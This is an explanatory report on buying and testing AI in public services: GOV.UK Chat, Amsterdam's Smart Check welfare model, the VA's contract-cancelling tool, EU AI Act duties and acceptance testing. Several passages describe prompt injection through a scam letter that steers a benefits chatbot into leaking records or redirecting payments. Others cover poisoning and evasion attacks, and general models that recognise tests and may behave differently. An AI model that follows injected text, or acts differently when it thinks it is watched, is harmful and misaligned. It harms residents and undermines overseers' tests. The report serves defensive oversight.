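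GDS recorded 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into giving inappropriate or harmful responses during its two later pilots, about one for every 52 questions. It reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. By the rule used earlier for misheard insulin readings, 508 failed attempts are still compatible with a success rate of about 0.6%. More determined attackers could succeed more often, and the count may leave out attempts that nobody recognised.

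These safeguards also slow the chatbot down. Users liked a version that showed the start of an answer while the model was still writing the rest, but GDS would have to redesign some of its checks to offer this.

Prompt injection is a different problem, in which a model treats text it reads as instructions. The text may come from the user or from a document the model processes for the user. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that language models have no firm internal boundary between instructions and data, and that developers may never be able to eliminate this weakness. It advised developers to use ordinary software controls to limit what a system can do, instead of relying only on filters to catch malicious text.

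GOV.UK Chat retrieves only official guidance, so outsiders would have to get their text onto a government page before the model would retrieve it. A chatbot that searched the whole web or read letters that users uploaded would be exposed to text from anyone.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology described two weaknesses of classifiers in its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning. In poisoning, someone corrupts the training data. For instance, if a fixed-answer system learned from users' feedback, a group could submit false ratings until the system linked questions about tips to the wrong answer. In evasion, someone crafts an input so that the model misclassifies it. Poisoned data can also harm general models, so only part of this risk is specific to classifiers.

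Evasion matters less for a public information service than for fraud detection, because people who deliberately confuse a fixed-answer system mostly mislead themselves. Poisoning can harm other users, but the system can still give only the 300 approved answers. Auditors can look for poisoning by running a protected set of test questions after each retraining. They can't list every possible output of a general model, as they can for the fixed-answer system.

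### Access to records and tools

The harm from any of these attacks depends on what the chatbot can reach. Some people in GDS's pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. GDS is also considering a chatbot that carries out tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations*. Suppose a resident asks a benefits chatbot to summarise a letter that turns out to be a scam, and the letter contains text intended to steer the model:

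| What the chatbot can do | Worst likely result |
|---|---|
| Answer from public guidance | A misleading summary |
| Read the resident's records | Private information reaches the scammer, if the chatbot can also send messages or open links |
| Change the resident's records | The next benefit payment goes to the scammer's account |

The model makes the same mistake each time, but the consequences get worse, and people may be less likely to catch the error. A resident can reread a strange summary, but might not notice a changed account number until a payment goes missing.

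A classifier connected to the same tools would also be riskier than one that only displays text. It might classify "I don't want to cancel my claim" as a request to cancel. But it could start only the actions on its list, and nothing written in a letter could add to that list.

A public body can limit the damage from either design with ordinary software. The system that holds the records can restrict each session to the files of the person who has signed in, whatever the chatbot requests. It can also require that person to confirm any change on a separate screen that shows the old and new account numbers. The simplest option is for the chatbot to link to the official form, which residents fill in themselves.

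## Flagging welfare claims and government contracts

Dutch authorities have used software for more than twenty years to decide which of the forms residents send in need a closer look, sometimes disastrously. Over six years, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over this in 2021.

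Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a narrow model called Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid such failures. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a Pulitzer Center reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the project. The magazine investigated it with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who tested the model and published their methods. In 2025, a programmer at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) took about a day to build a tool that used a general model to pick out contracts for cancellation.

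### How Smart Check scored an application

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and, in some cases, visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, flag fewer people and find more of the applications with errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

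Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable type of model that learns a separate curve *f* for each feature and adds up the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Here *p* is the risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The model resembles a credit scorecard, except that its curves are fitted during training. Staff can plot each curve and see, for example, how much a fourth registered address adds to the score. Models of this type can also include terms for pairs of features.

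The 15 features included past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Other features could still do the same, since a recent migrant, for example, may have an unusual address history.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that these labels were partly subjective. They also covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate, much as a lender's data cover only the people it lent to.

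### The first bias test

In May 2022, the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives four ways of comparing the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people who needed no investigation (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
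| Share of people needing no investigation who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants when judged by the false discovery rate, but harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

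The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing such a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

### Why two fairness measures can conflict

The percentages in the table imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the other applicants in that data needed investigation. This gap may reflect real differences, biased labels or both. When the underlying rates differ, a model that makes mistakes generally can't be equally fair by every measure.

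Suppose two groups each have 200 applicants. In group A, 100 applications need investigation, and in group B only 40 do. The model catches 80% of these in both groups, and the city can choose which measure to equalise:

| Measure made equal | Group | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | A | 80 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
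| | B | 32 | 32 | 20% | 50% |
| False discovery rate | A | 80 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| | B | 32 | 8 | 5% | 20% |

In the first case, people with nothing wrong in their applications are equally likely to be investigated in both groups, but half of the flags in group B are mistakes. In the second, a flag is equally reliable for both groups, but people with nothing wrong in their applications are four times as likely to be investigated in group A as in group B.

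The conflict follows from how the measures are defined. If *b* is the share of a group that needs investigation, *s* is the sensitivity and FPR is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{\text{FPR} \times (1-b)}{\text{FPR} \times (1-b) + s \times b}$$

If *s* and FPR are the same in both groups, the group with the lower *b* has a higher false discovery rate unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. The city could equalise the two rates by letting sensitivity differ. If the model caught only 20 of the 100 cases in group A and wrongly flagged 5 people there, both groups would have a false positive rate of 5% and a false discovery rate of 20%. But the model would miss 80% of the cases in group A and only 20% of those in group B.

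Equality on every measure of bias at once is mathematically impossible, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the conflict when it says that reducing one kind of bias is mathematically guaranteed to increase another.

### Reweighting the past cases

The city tried to remove the bias against migrants by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each non-Western problem case counts as 0.83 of a case and each Western one as 1.25, both groups have the equivalent of about 50 problem cases. For cases without problems, the weights are swapped, with 1.25 for non-Western applicants and 0.83 for Western ones. Neither group then looks riskier in the training data, so features that stand in for nationality are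 less useful for predicting problems. These numbers are invented, but the city's weights followed the same pattern.

After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

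*Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, states that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. These claims predate the live pilot but were still in the entry in September 2025, when its status was already "out of use".

### What happened with real applicants

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in spring and summer 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

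The extra flags are the easier problem to explain. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low because the training data contained far more problem cases than the real population. Suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications need investigation, and that such cases look the same in both. A score of 0.56 would then mean about a 9% chance that an application needs investigation. The city could have compensated for this poor calibration by raising the threshold.

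The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Dataset shift may have played a part, because the pilot had different applicants from the earlier test, and so may chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in seven even if the model treated both sexes equally. But a small pilot can't show that a model is fair either. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

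The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the MIT Technology Review article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applicants.

De Koning and others wanted perhaps another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected.

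### Objections to screening welfare claimants at all

Some critics thought no amount of testing could make Smart Check acceptable. The Participation Council, which represents Amsterdam's benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 it still asked the city to end the project. The council wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are presumably more common than fraud, but most of the people it scored had still done nothing wrong.

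Proportionality had already been the deciding issue in a Dutch court case about SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes how a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. The ruling applied only to that law and did not prohibit all such systems.

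Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that reweighting could equalise results for migrants overall while leaving migrant women worse off. Correcting that could still leave migrant women in certain neighbourhoods worse off, and the same problem could recur in ever smaller groups. The pilot was too small to check for this. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide 1,600 people into 32 groups averaging 50 people each. If the model wrongly flags 10% of people, that is an average of five per group, too few to reveal anything but extreme bias.

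De Zwart also questions whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do. He asks why the city doesn't build a model to find people entitled to benefits who haven't applied. A right of appeal may do little to ease such concerns. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

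Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The other options have drawbacks too. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant's home, which treated everyone alike but was far more intrusive. Investigating people at random would spread the burden evenly on average, but if 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 investigations would find no fraud.

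The objections are most convincing when a flag leads to bank account checks and home visits, because the investigation harms people even if it clears them. They would be weaker if a flag led only to a phone call offering help with the form.

### A general model for cancelling contracts

In February 2025, President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 of them. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started work there on March 17 for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. The next day, he wrote the first version of a tool to flag contracts that could be cancelled, which he called "munchable", using AI to write some of the code. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the list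 of contracts the tool had flagged.

The tool sent only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, to an older OpenAI model. The model processed this text twice, first to extract details such as the contract's number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was munchable. OpenAI had models that could read more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use one the VA already had under contract.

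The prompt, which ProPublica analysed with outside experts, required difficult judgements. The model had to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and flag those for work that VA staff could do themselves. It had to judge whether prices were reasonable without information about normal prices. The prompt did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain which contracts the law requires. Lavingia had added clarifications after earlier errors, but only for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

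| Contract | Model's reason for flagging it | What the model overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Internet service | Far removed from patient care and could probably be done in-house | VA offices need the internet |
| Checks on medical records and billing | Essential, but administrative | Its own statement that the work was essential |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts | No evidence of direct clinical support | Staff use the lifts to move patients safely |

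For the ceiling lifts, the model marked every field as "not found" but still gave a verdict. The sepsis model COMPOSER avoids this kind of error by withholding a score when a patient's record is too unfamiliar. Lavingia could have added a simple rule that sent contracts with missing details to a person.

The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The model sometimes picked up an irrelevant number from the page, and sometimes the tool gave it an outdated version of the contract. Ordinary software could have looked up the correct values in a public database, and counting repeated values would have exposed the error in seconds. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values.

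### How the VA used the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with these at the top, and said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. Its reporters found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. Officials may have chosen these contracts for other reasons, so the overlap doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations. The tool can't have caused the 585 cancellations in *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2025), because the department announced them almost two weeks before the tool existed.

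The VA defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He also said the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

The protection this gave depended on how much time reviewers had. On February 21, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions and get their decisions approved, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a blog's account of a report by the VA's inspector general. When some offices missed the deadline, senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations anyway. Staff sometimes had to defend a contract in 255 characters or fewer. All this happened before Lavingia arrived, so it doesn't show how carefully staff checked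 his list. The inspector general also found that staff generally followed the rules for ending contracts, according to Heckman's *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (2026).

The VA terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions that the inspector general examined. They were worth $1.1 billion, not the $120.9 billion that the VA had first reported, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). One contract listed in a report to Congress at over $21 billion was worth about $74 million. The inspector general blamed a faulty dashboard and officials who didn't understand contracting terms, so the inflated values didn't come from a language model.

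### The technology and the institution

Amsterdam's tests revealed Smart Check's bias before the city adopted it permanently. The tests didn't give the city a way to remove the bias, and about 1,600 real applicants still went through a flawed system. VA officials received the general model's list without any comparable test.

The VA could have done a basic test by asking experienced staff to judge 300 contracts, running the tool on the same ones and counting how many essential contracts it flagged. Outsiders could also read the tool's instructions, because Lavingia published a version of the code in late March. Reading them can reveal an undefined term or a missing rule, but not the error rate. ProPublica's examples prove that serious errors occurred, but they don't establish the rate either.

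Narrow models don't always get tested either. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own for bias. Even simple rules can go unexamined for years. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a rule-based system that scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023 to check for misuse of grants. It contributed to indirect discrimination, although anyone at the agency could have followed its rules.

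Institutions can also test general models thoroughly, as the British government did with GOV.UK Chat. Oversight can vary even within one department. In 2026, FedScoop reported that the VA's inspector general had found clinical staff using general chat tools without proper oversight, while a pilot of an AI tool for drafting clinical notes seemed to have more governance. Most of the difference between Smart Check and the contract tool seems to come from the institutions. Amsterdam spent years looking for reasons to stop, while the VA was working to a 30-day deadline.

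Using a general model still made it easier to skip the tests. To train a narrow model, Lavingia would have needed hundreds or thousands of contracts that staff had already labeled as essential or not. Labeling them would have forced the VA to decide what counts as essential, and some could have served as a test set. A general model needs only a page of instructions, so a department in a hurry can have a working tool before anyone has agreed on which answers are correct.

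A newer model could read whole contracts and would probably misread fewer values. But someone would still have to supply the missing definitions and the fact that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from taking work in-house. The model could also be manipulated. After Lavingia published the code, contractors wrote to him hoping to keep their contracts. Contractors who know the instructions have an incentive to get the words "direct patient care" onto the first page of their next agreement.

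Human review also protected people less in Amsterdam than at the VA. A careful VA reviewer could catch a wrongly flagged contract before anyone was harmed. An Amsterdam official could dismiss a wrong flag early, but once a full investigation had started, the applicant could face a home visit and weeks without money, even if the investigation cleared them.

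## What procurement guidance asks a buyer to check

Sahil Lavingia could build the VA's contract tool in a day partly because the department already had a language model under contract. A public body that buys a new system can demand evidence first, and several governments publish guidance on what to ask for. Most of it concerns how buyers will use the system, and little of it helps them choose between a narrow model and a general one.

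### Where guidance prefers the simpler model

The UK Government's 2025 AI playbook comes closest to stating a preference for narrow models. It tells departments to choose the most suitable model for the job and to accept that "more established technologies" may solve the problem more easily. It describes conventional machine learning, rather than deep learning, as the first choice for simpler tasks because conventional methods can need less data and computing power. It also advises departments to avoid less explainable methods where explainability is essential, but lets them decide when it is.

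The playbook lists two uses to avoid, and notes that there are others:

- fully automated decision-making, especially for significant decisions such as those about someone's health or safety
- relying on AI alone in high-risk areas, where it could harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, or the environment

Both warnings apply equally to narrow and general models. The UK's *Generative AI framework for HM Government* (2024), which the playbook replaced, was stricter about general models. It also advised against generative AI where a service needs very fast responses, highly accurate results or an explanation of every step in a decision. The warning about accuracy is now dated, but the one about speed still applies to card payments, and the one about explanations still applies to loan refusals.

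England's health service also asks buyers to consider simpler options. Its digital unit, NHSX, published a buyer's guide in 2020 that begins with the questions of what problem the buyer wants to solve and whether AI is the right solution. The guide predates ChatGPT and doesn't help buyers choose between narrow and general AI.

US federal guidance on buying AI favours neither narrow nor general models. The main document is memorandum M-25-22, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. According to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, it covers a purchase from market research to the end of the contract, including how to monitor performance and avoid depending on one supplier. A companion memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. Agencies must provide human oversight,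 offer appeals to people affected by decisions, and pause or stop any use that does not meet these minimums, the National Law Review reports. A third memorandum, M-26-04 from December 2025, applies only to large language models. It covers truthfulness and political neutrality but does not address whether a simpler model would be enough.

The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025, also don't address whether to choose a specialized or a general model. The clauses are voluntary, and the system's use determines whether a buyer needs the full version for high-risk systems or the light version for others. Sector regulators don't address the choice either, since US bank guidance on models excludes generative AI and the FDA's proposed grid ranks devices by independence and consequences.

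### Credit, benefits and medical devices under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also classifies systems mainly by use. A boosted-tree model and a general model that both score loan applicants are both high-risk, which means their makers have to manage risks, document the design, keep records and allow for human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties by more than a year for credit and benefits and by a year for medical devices:

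| Use | Treatment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people's creditworthiness | High-risk | December 2, 2027 |
| Deciding who is eligible for public benefits | High-risk | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical devices | High-risk if the AI is the device or a safety component, and the device needs an outside assessment | August 2, 2028 |
| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit-scoring category | |

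The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Until the others arrive, buyers have no common benchmark for accuracy or record-keeping and have to set their own.

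The Act favours simpler systems in two ways. It does not cover rules written entirely by people, because they do not count as AI. Such rules can still do harm, as the Dutch system for checking student grants did. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting benefit forms by type, as long as they do not profile people. That exemption depends on the task, so a general model restricted to sorting forms could qualify.

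A system already on the market when the new requirements take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if unchanged. A bank could keep an old scorecard unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. A general model is less likely to stay exempt, because its supplier may replace it within months and the replacement could count as a significant change. The exemption gives lenders a reason to keep old scorecards even if they have become less accurate.

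### How a buyer can become the provider

Most duties under the Act fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has fewer. If a bank buys a model sold for credit scoring, the seller is the provider. But if the bank prompts a general office assistant to score loan applicants, the bank may become the provider.

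The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general system as high-risk from the start if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. One sentence in the terms of service does not count as an exclusion if the advertising promotes such uses. But if the supplier clearly excludes them and a bank uses the system to score applicants anyway, the bank has changed the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The guidelines, published as a draft in May, are not binding.

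A bank in this position needs information that only the supplier has. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the original provider must share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a bank that ignored such an exclusion cannot claim this help. A separate rule requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it, including free and open-source general models. A buyer should ask to see that agreement.

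The kind of model also affects which bodies can assess a medical device. The amendments give assessment bodies separate codes for machine learning on structured data, text and images, and another for generative AI. A body with the code for images could assess mammogram software but would need the generative AI code to assess a device built on a general model. Providers of credit and benefits systems assess their own work, so the buyer's test may be the only independent one.

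### Defining the task and testing it locally

The hospital in the first section wanted software to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. The UK Government advises buyers to begin their requirements with a statement of the problem. The hospital should also write down what the system must not do, such as recommend treatment, or sort letters about children if nobody has tested it on such letters.

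A narrow model can only sort, but it would also score a letter about a child or a discharge summary filed by mistake, so the hospital needs to check its inputs. With a general model, the hospital also has to limit the answers it can return. Software can reject anything except "urgent", "routine" or "ask a nurse", and the hospital can deny staff an open chat window to the same system. Unofficial use is hard to spot. The UK Government's *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* warns that when someone privately uses a generative tool without checking its output, this may go unnoticed until the problem becomes a crisis.

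For the test, the hospital can draw recent letters at random and have two nurses sort them without seeing the software's answers. The playbook also recommends testing extreme and rare events. The hospital should report those results separately, since a test full of difficult letters would exaggerate the everyday error rate. It should also not show the supplier the test letters, because the supplier could then tune a narrow model's threshold or a general model's prompt to suit them.

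The hospital should run the same letters through a simple baseline, such as a rule that marks a letter urgent if it contains "suspected cancer" or one of 20 other phrases. If the rule catches 85 of 100 urgent letters and the model catches 88, the difference could easily be due to chance, and staff can audit the rule in an afternoon. The hospital should also compare a general model with a narrow one. It can cheaply train a text classifier on the years of letters that nurses have already sorted, and find out whether the general model's extra range improves the sorting.

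### How many cases the test needs

The UK Government's *AI Insights*, a guide to generative AI last updated in December 2025, calls for thorough testing and for comparing outputs with known answers or expert judgement. It does not specify how many cases to test, but a hospital can calculate the number from the error rate it wants to rule out.

Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that the software makes a serious error on fewer than 1% of letters. A serious error here means marking an urgent letter routine. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* random letters would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The hospital needs that chance to be at most 5%:

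$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

It therefore needs 299 letters with no serious error, which is close to the 300 given by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for misheard insulin readings. If the hospital wants to allow for a mistake or two, it needs a larger test:

| Serious errors allowed | Letters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

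The hospital has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 299 letters, finds an error and then extends the test to 473, the software gets a second chance to pass and the hospital's confidence falls below 95%. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail the 299-letter test about a quarter of the time, so a hospital that expects a very good but imperfect system may prefer a larger test.

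A 1% limit can also be much weaker than it sounds. If only 5% of letters are urgent, a system that makes serious errors on 1% of all letters misses a fifth of the urgent ones. To rule out a miss rate of 1% among urgent letters, the hospital needs to test the system on 299 of them. A random sample would need about 6,000 letters to include that many, but staff can find urgent letters faster by looking up patients who later turned out to need prompt treatment. That sample may leave out patients whose urgency nobody ever recognised.

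The calculation is the same for both kinds of model, but general models make it easier to misuse. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the hospital writes five prompts that all have this rate and tests each on new letters, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The hospital should therefore choose the prompt, or a narrow model's threshold, using one set of letters and run the final test once on another.

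A general model's answers can vary between runs, so the hospital should run each letter through it several times and count the letter as an error if any run gets it badly wrong. Ten runs of 30 letters are not a substitute for 300 different letters, because they don't test the kinds of letter missing from the 30. A narrow model with fixed weights needs only one run per letter.

### Fixing the version and requiring notice of changes

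The test result applies only to the version tested. If the hospital runs a narrow model on its own computers, it can record a digital fingerprint of the model file and check later that nothing has changed. A general model usually runs on the supplier's computers, where the buyer may see only a product name. Some suppliers keep the same name when they replace the model, while others offer dated versions that stay available until a set retirement date. The contract should specify a dated version and how long it will remain available.

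The buyer's check should cover the rest of the system as well as the model. A supplier can change the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the library of documents without changing the model, and any of these changes can alter the answers. An update to a narrow product can also alter its answers, for instance if new software converts laboratory units differently.

UK Government guidance requires departments to study a new model's behaviour and test how attackers could exploit it before they switch to it. A department that develops with a small model and then deploys a larger one has to repeat all the tests and add new ones for the larger model's additional abilities. The guidance also recommends building systems so that staff can swap the model easily, because the best one for a task may change. This reduces dependence on one supplier, but each swap still requires new tests.

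The notice period therefore has to be long enough for a retest. A letter-sorting system can be retested quickly, because nurses have already judged the test letters and software can compare the new answers with theirs. Retesting a system that writes free text takes longer, because an update will change the wording of nearly every answer and someone has to judge most of them again. Thirty days might be plenty for retesting the letter sorter but too short for the free-text system.

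Buyers can also check for unannounced changes. The hospital could send the same 200 old letters through the system every week. Any difference in a narrow model's scores means that something has changed, but a general model may change a few answers even when nothing has changed. If about 4 of the 200 usually differ from week to week and 15 suddenly do, the hospital has good reason to call the supplier and repeat the full test.

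### Keeping logs and setting a stopping rule

The hospital needs logs that let it reconstruct what happened when something goes wrong. For a narrow model, a useful log entry includes the input, the score, the threshold and the version. For a general model, it also includes the full prompt, any documents the system retrieved, the settings, the answer and any action the system took. The UK Government tells departments to log all inputs and outputs during development and testing, and to make it possible to audit them once the system is in use. Under the EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must retain the logs they control for at least six months. Logs of whole letters contain far more private information than a list of scores, so the contract should also specify who can read them and whether the supplier may keep a copy.

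A stopping rule sets in advance how many errors will lead the hospital to switch the system off. Without one, staff who have worked on a project for years have to argue about each bad result. In this example, a nurse rereads 100 letters each month, chosen at random from those the software marked routine, and the hospital stops using the system if four or more were actually urgent. If 1% of the letters marked routine are urgent, the rule will be triggered by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, the rule has a 74% chance of stopping the system in the first month and about a 93% chance within two.

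The sample has to come from the letters marked routine because nurses will soon see the others anyway. The hospital can also add a rule for single events, such as pausing the system after any error that seriously harms a patient.

The hospital can stop using the model only if it has another way to sort the letters. The playbook recommends keeping a fallback process, which here would be nurses sorting them as before. If the model is narrow, the hospital may also be able to keep using it during the investigation by lowering the threshold for "urgent" and accepting more false alarms for a few weeks. It could replace a general model with the previous version, but only if the supplier still offers that version, so the contract should cover this too.

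### When a model recognises the test

An acceptance test is useful only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. A narrow model with fixed weights gives a letter the same score in a test as in real use. Some recent general models detect signs that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. In alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, some have generated text identifying the situation as a possible test. A good result in such an evaluation is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave once deployed.

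Alignment evaluations often use staged situations, such as a chance to break a rule unobserved. A test that has a model sort referral letters is much less likely to change its behaviour. A model may also detect signs of a test without acting differently. Changed behaviour is a more serious problem in misuse tests, such as hiding an instruction in a letter to see whether the model follows it, because they resemble alignment evaluations much more closely. A model that passes such a test might still follow a hidden instruction that looks like ordinary correspondence.

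The hospital can remove obvious clues that the letters are part of a test, such as patients called "Test Test" or 300 letters with the same date. A better method is to run the system silently on new letters as they arrive, through the same software it will use later, while nurses continue to make the decisions. These letters are real, so little about them distinguishes the trial from normal use.

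After launch, the hospital can compare the test results with those from a sample of live letters. Suppose the system made no serious errors on 299 test letters but 6 on the first 300 live ones. If the true error rate were the same in both groups, all six errors would fall in the live group about 1.6% of the time. Test recognition could explain the gap, but so could harder letters or an unannounced update. Checking the logged version and replaying the six letters several times under test conditions would help tell these explanations apart. If the version is unchanged and the system still gets the letters wrong, they were probably harder. If the same version gets them right every time, the hospital has reason to doubt its original test.
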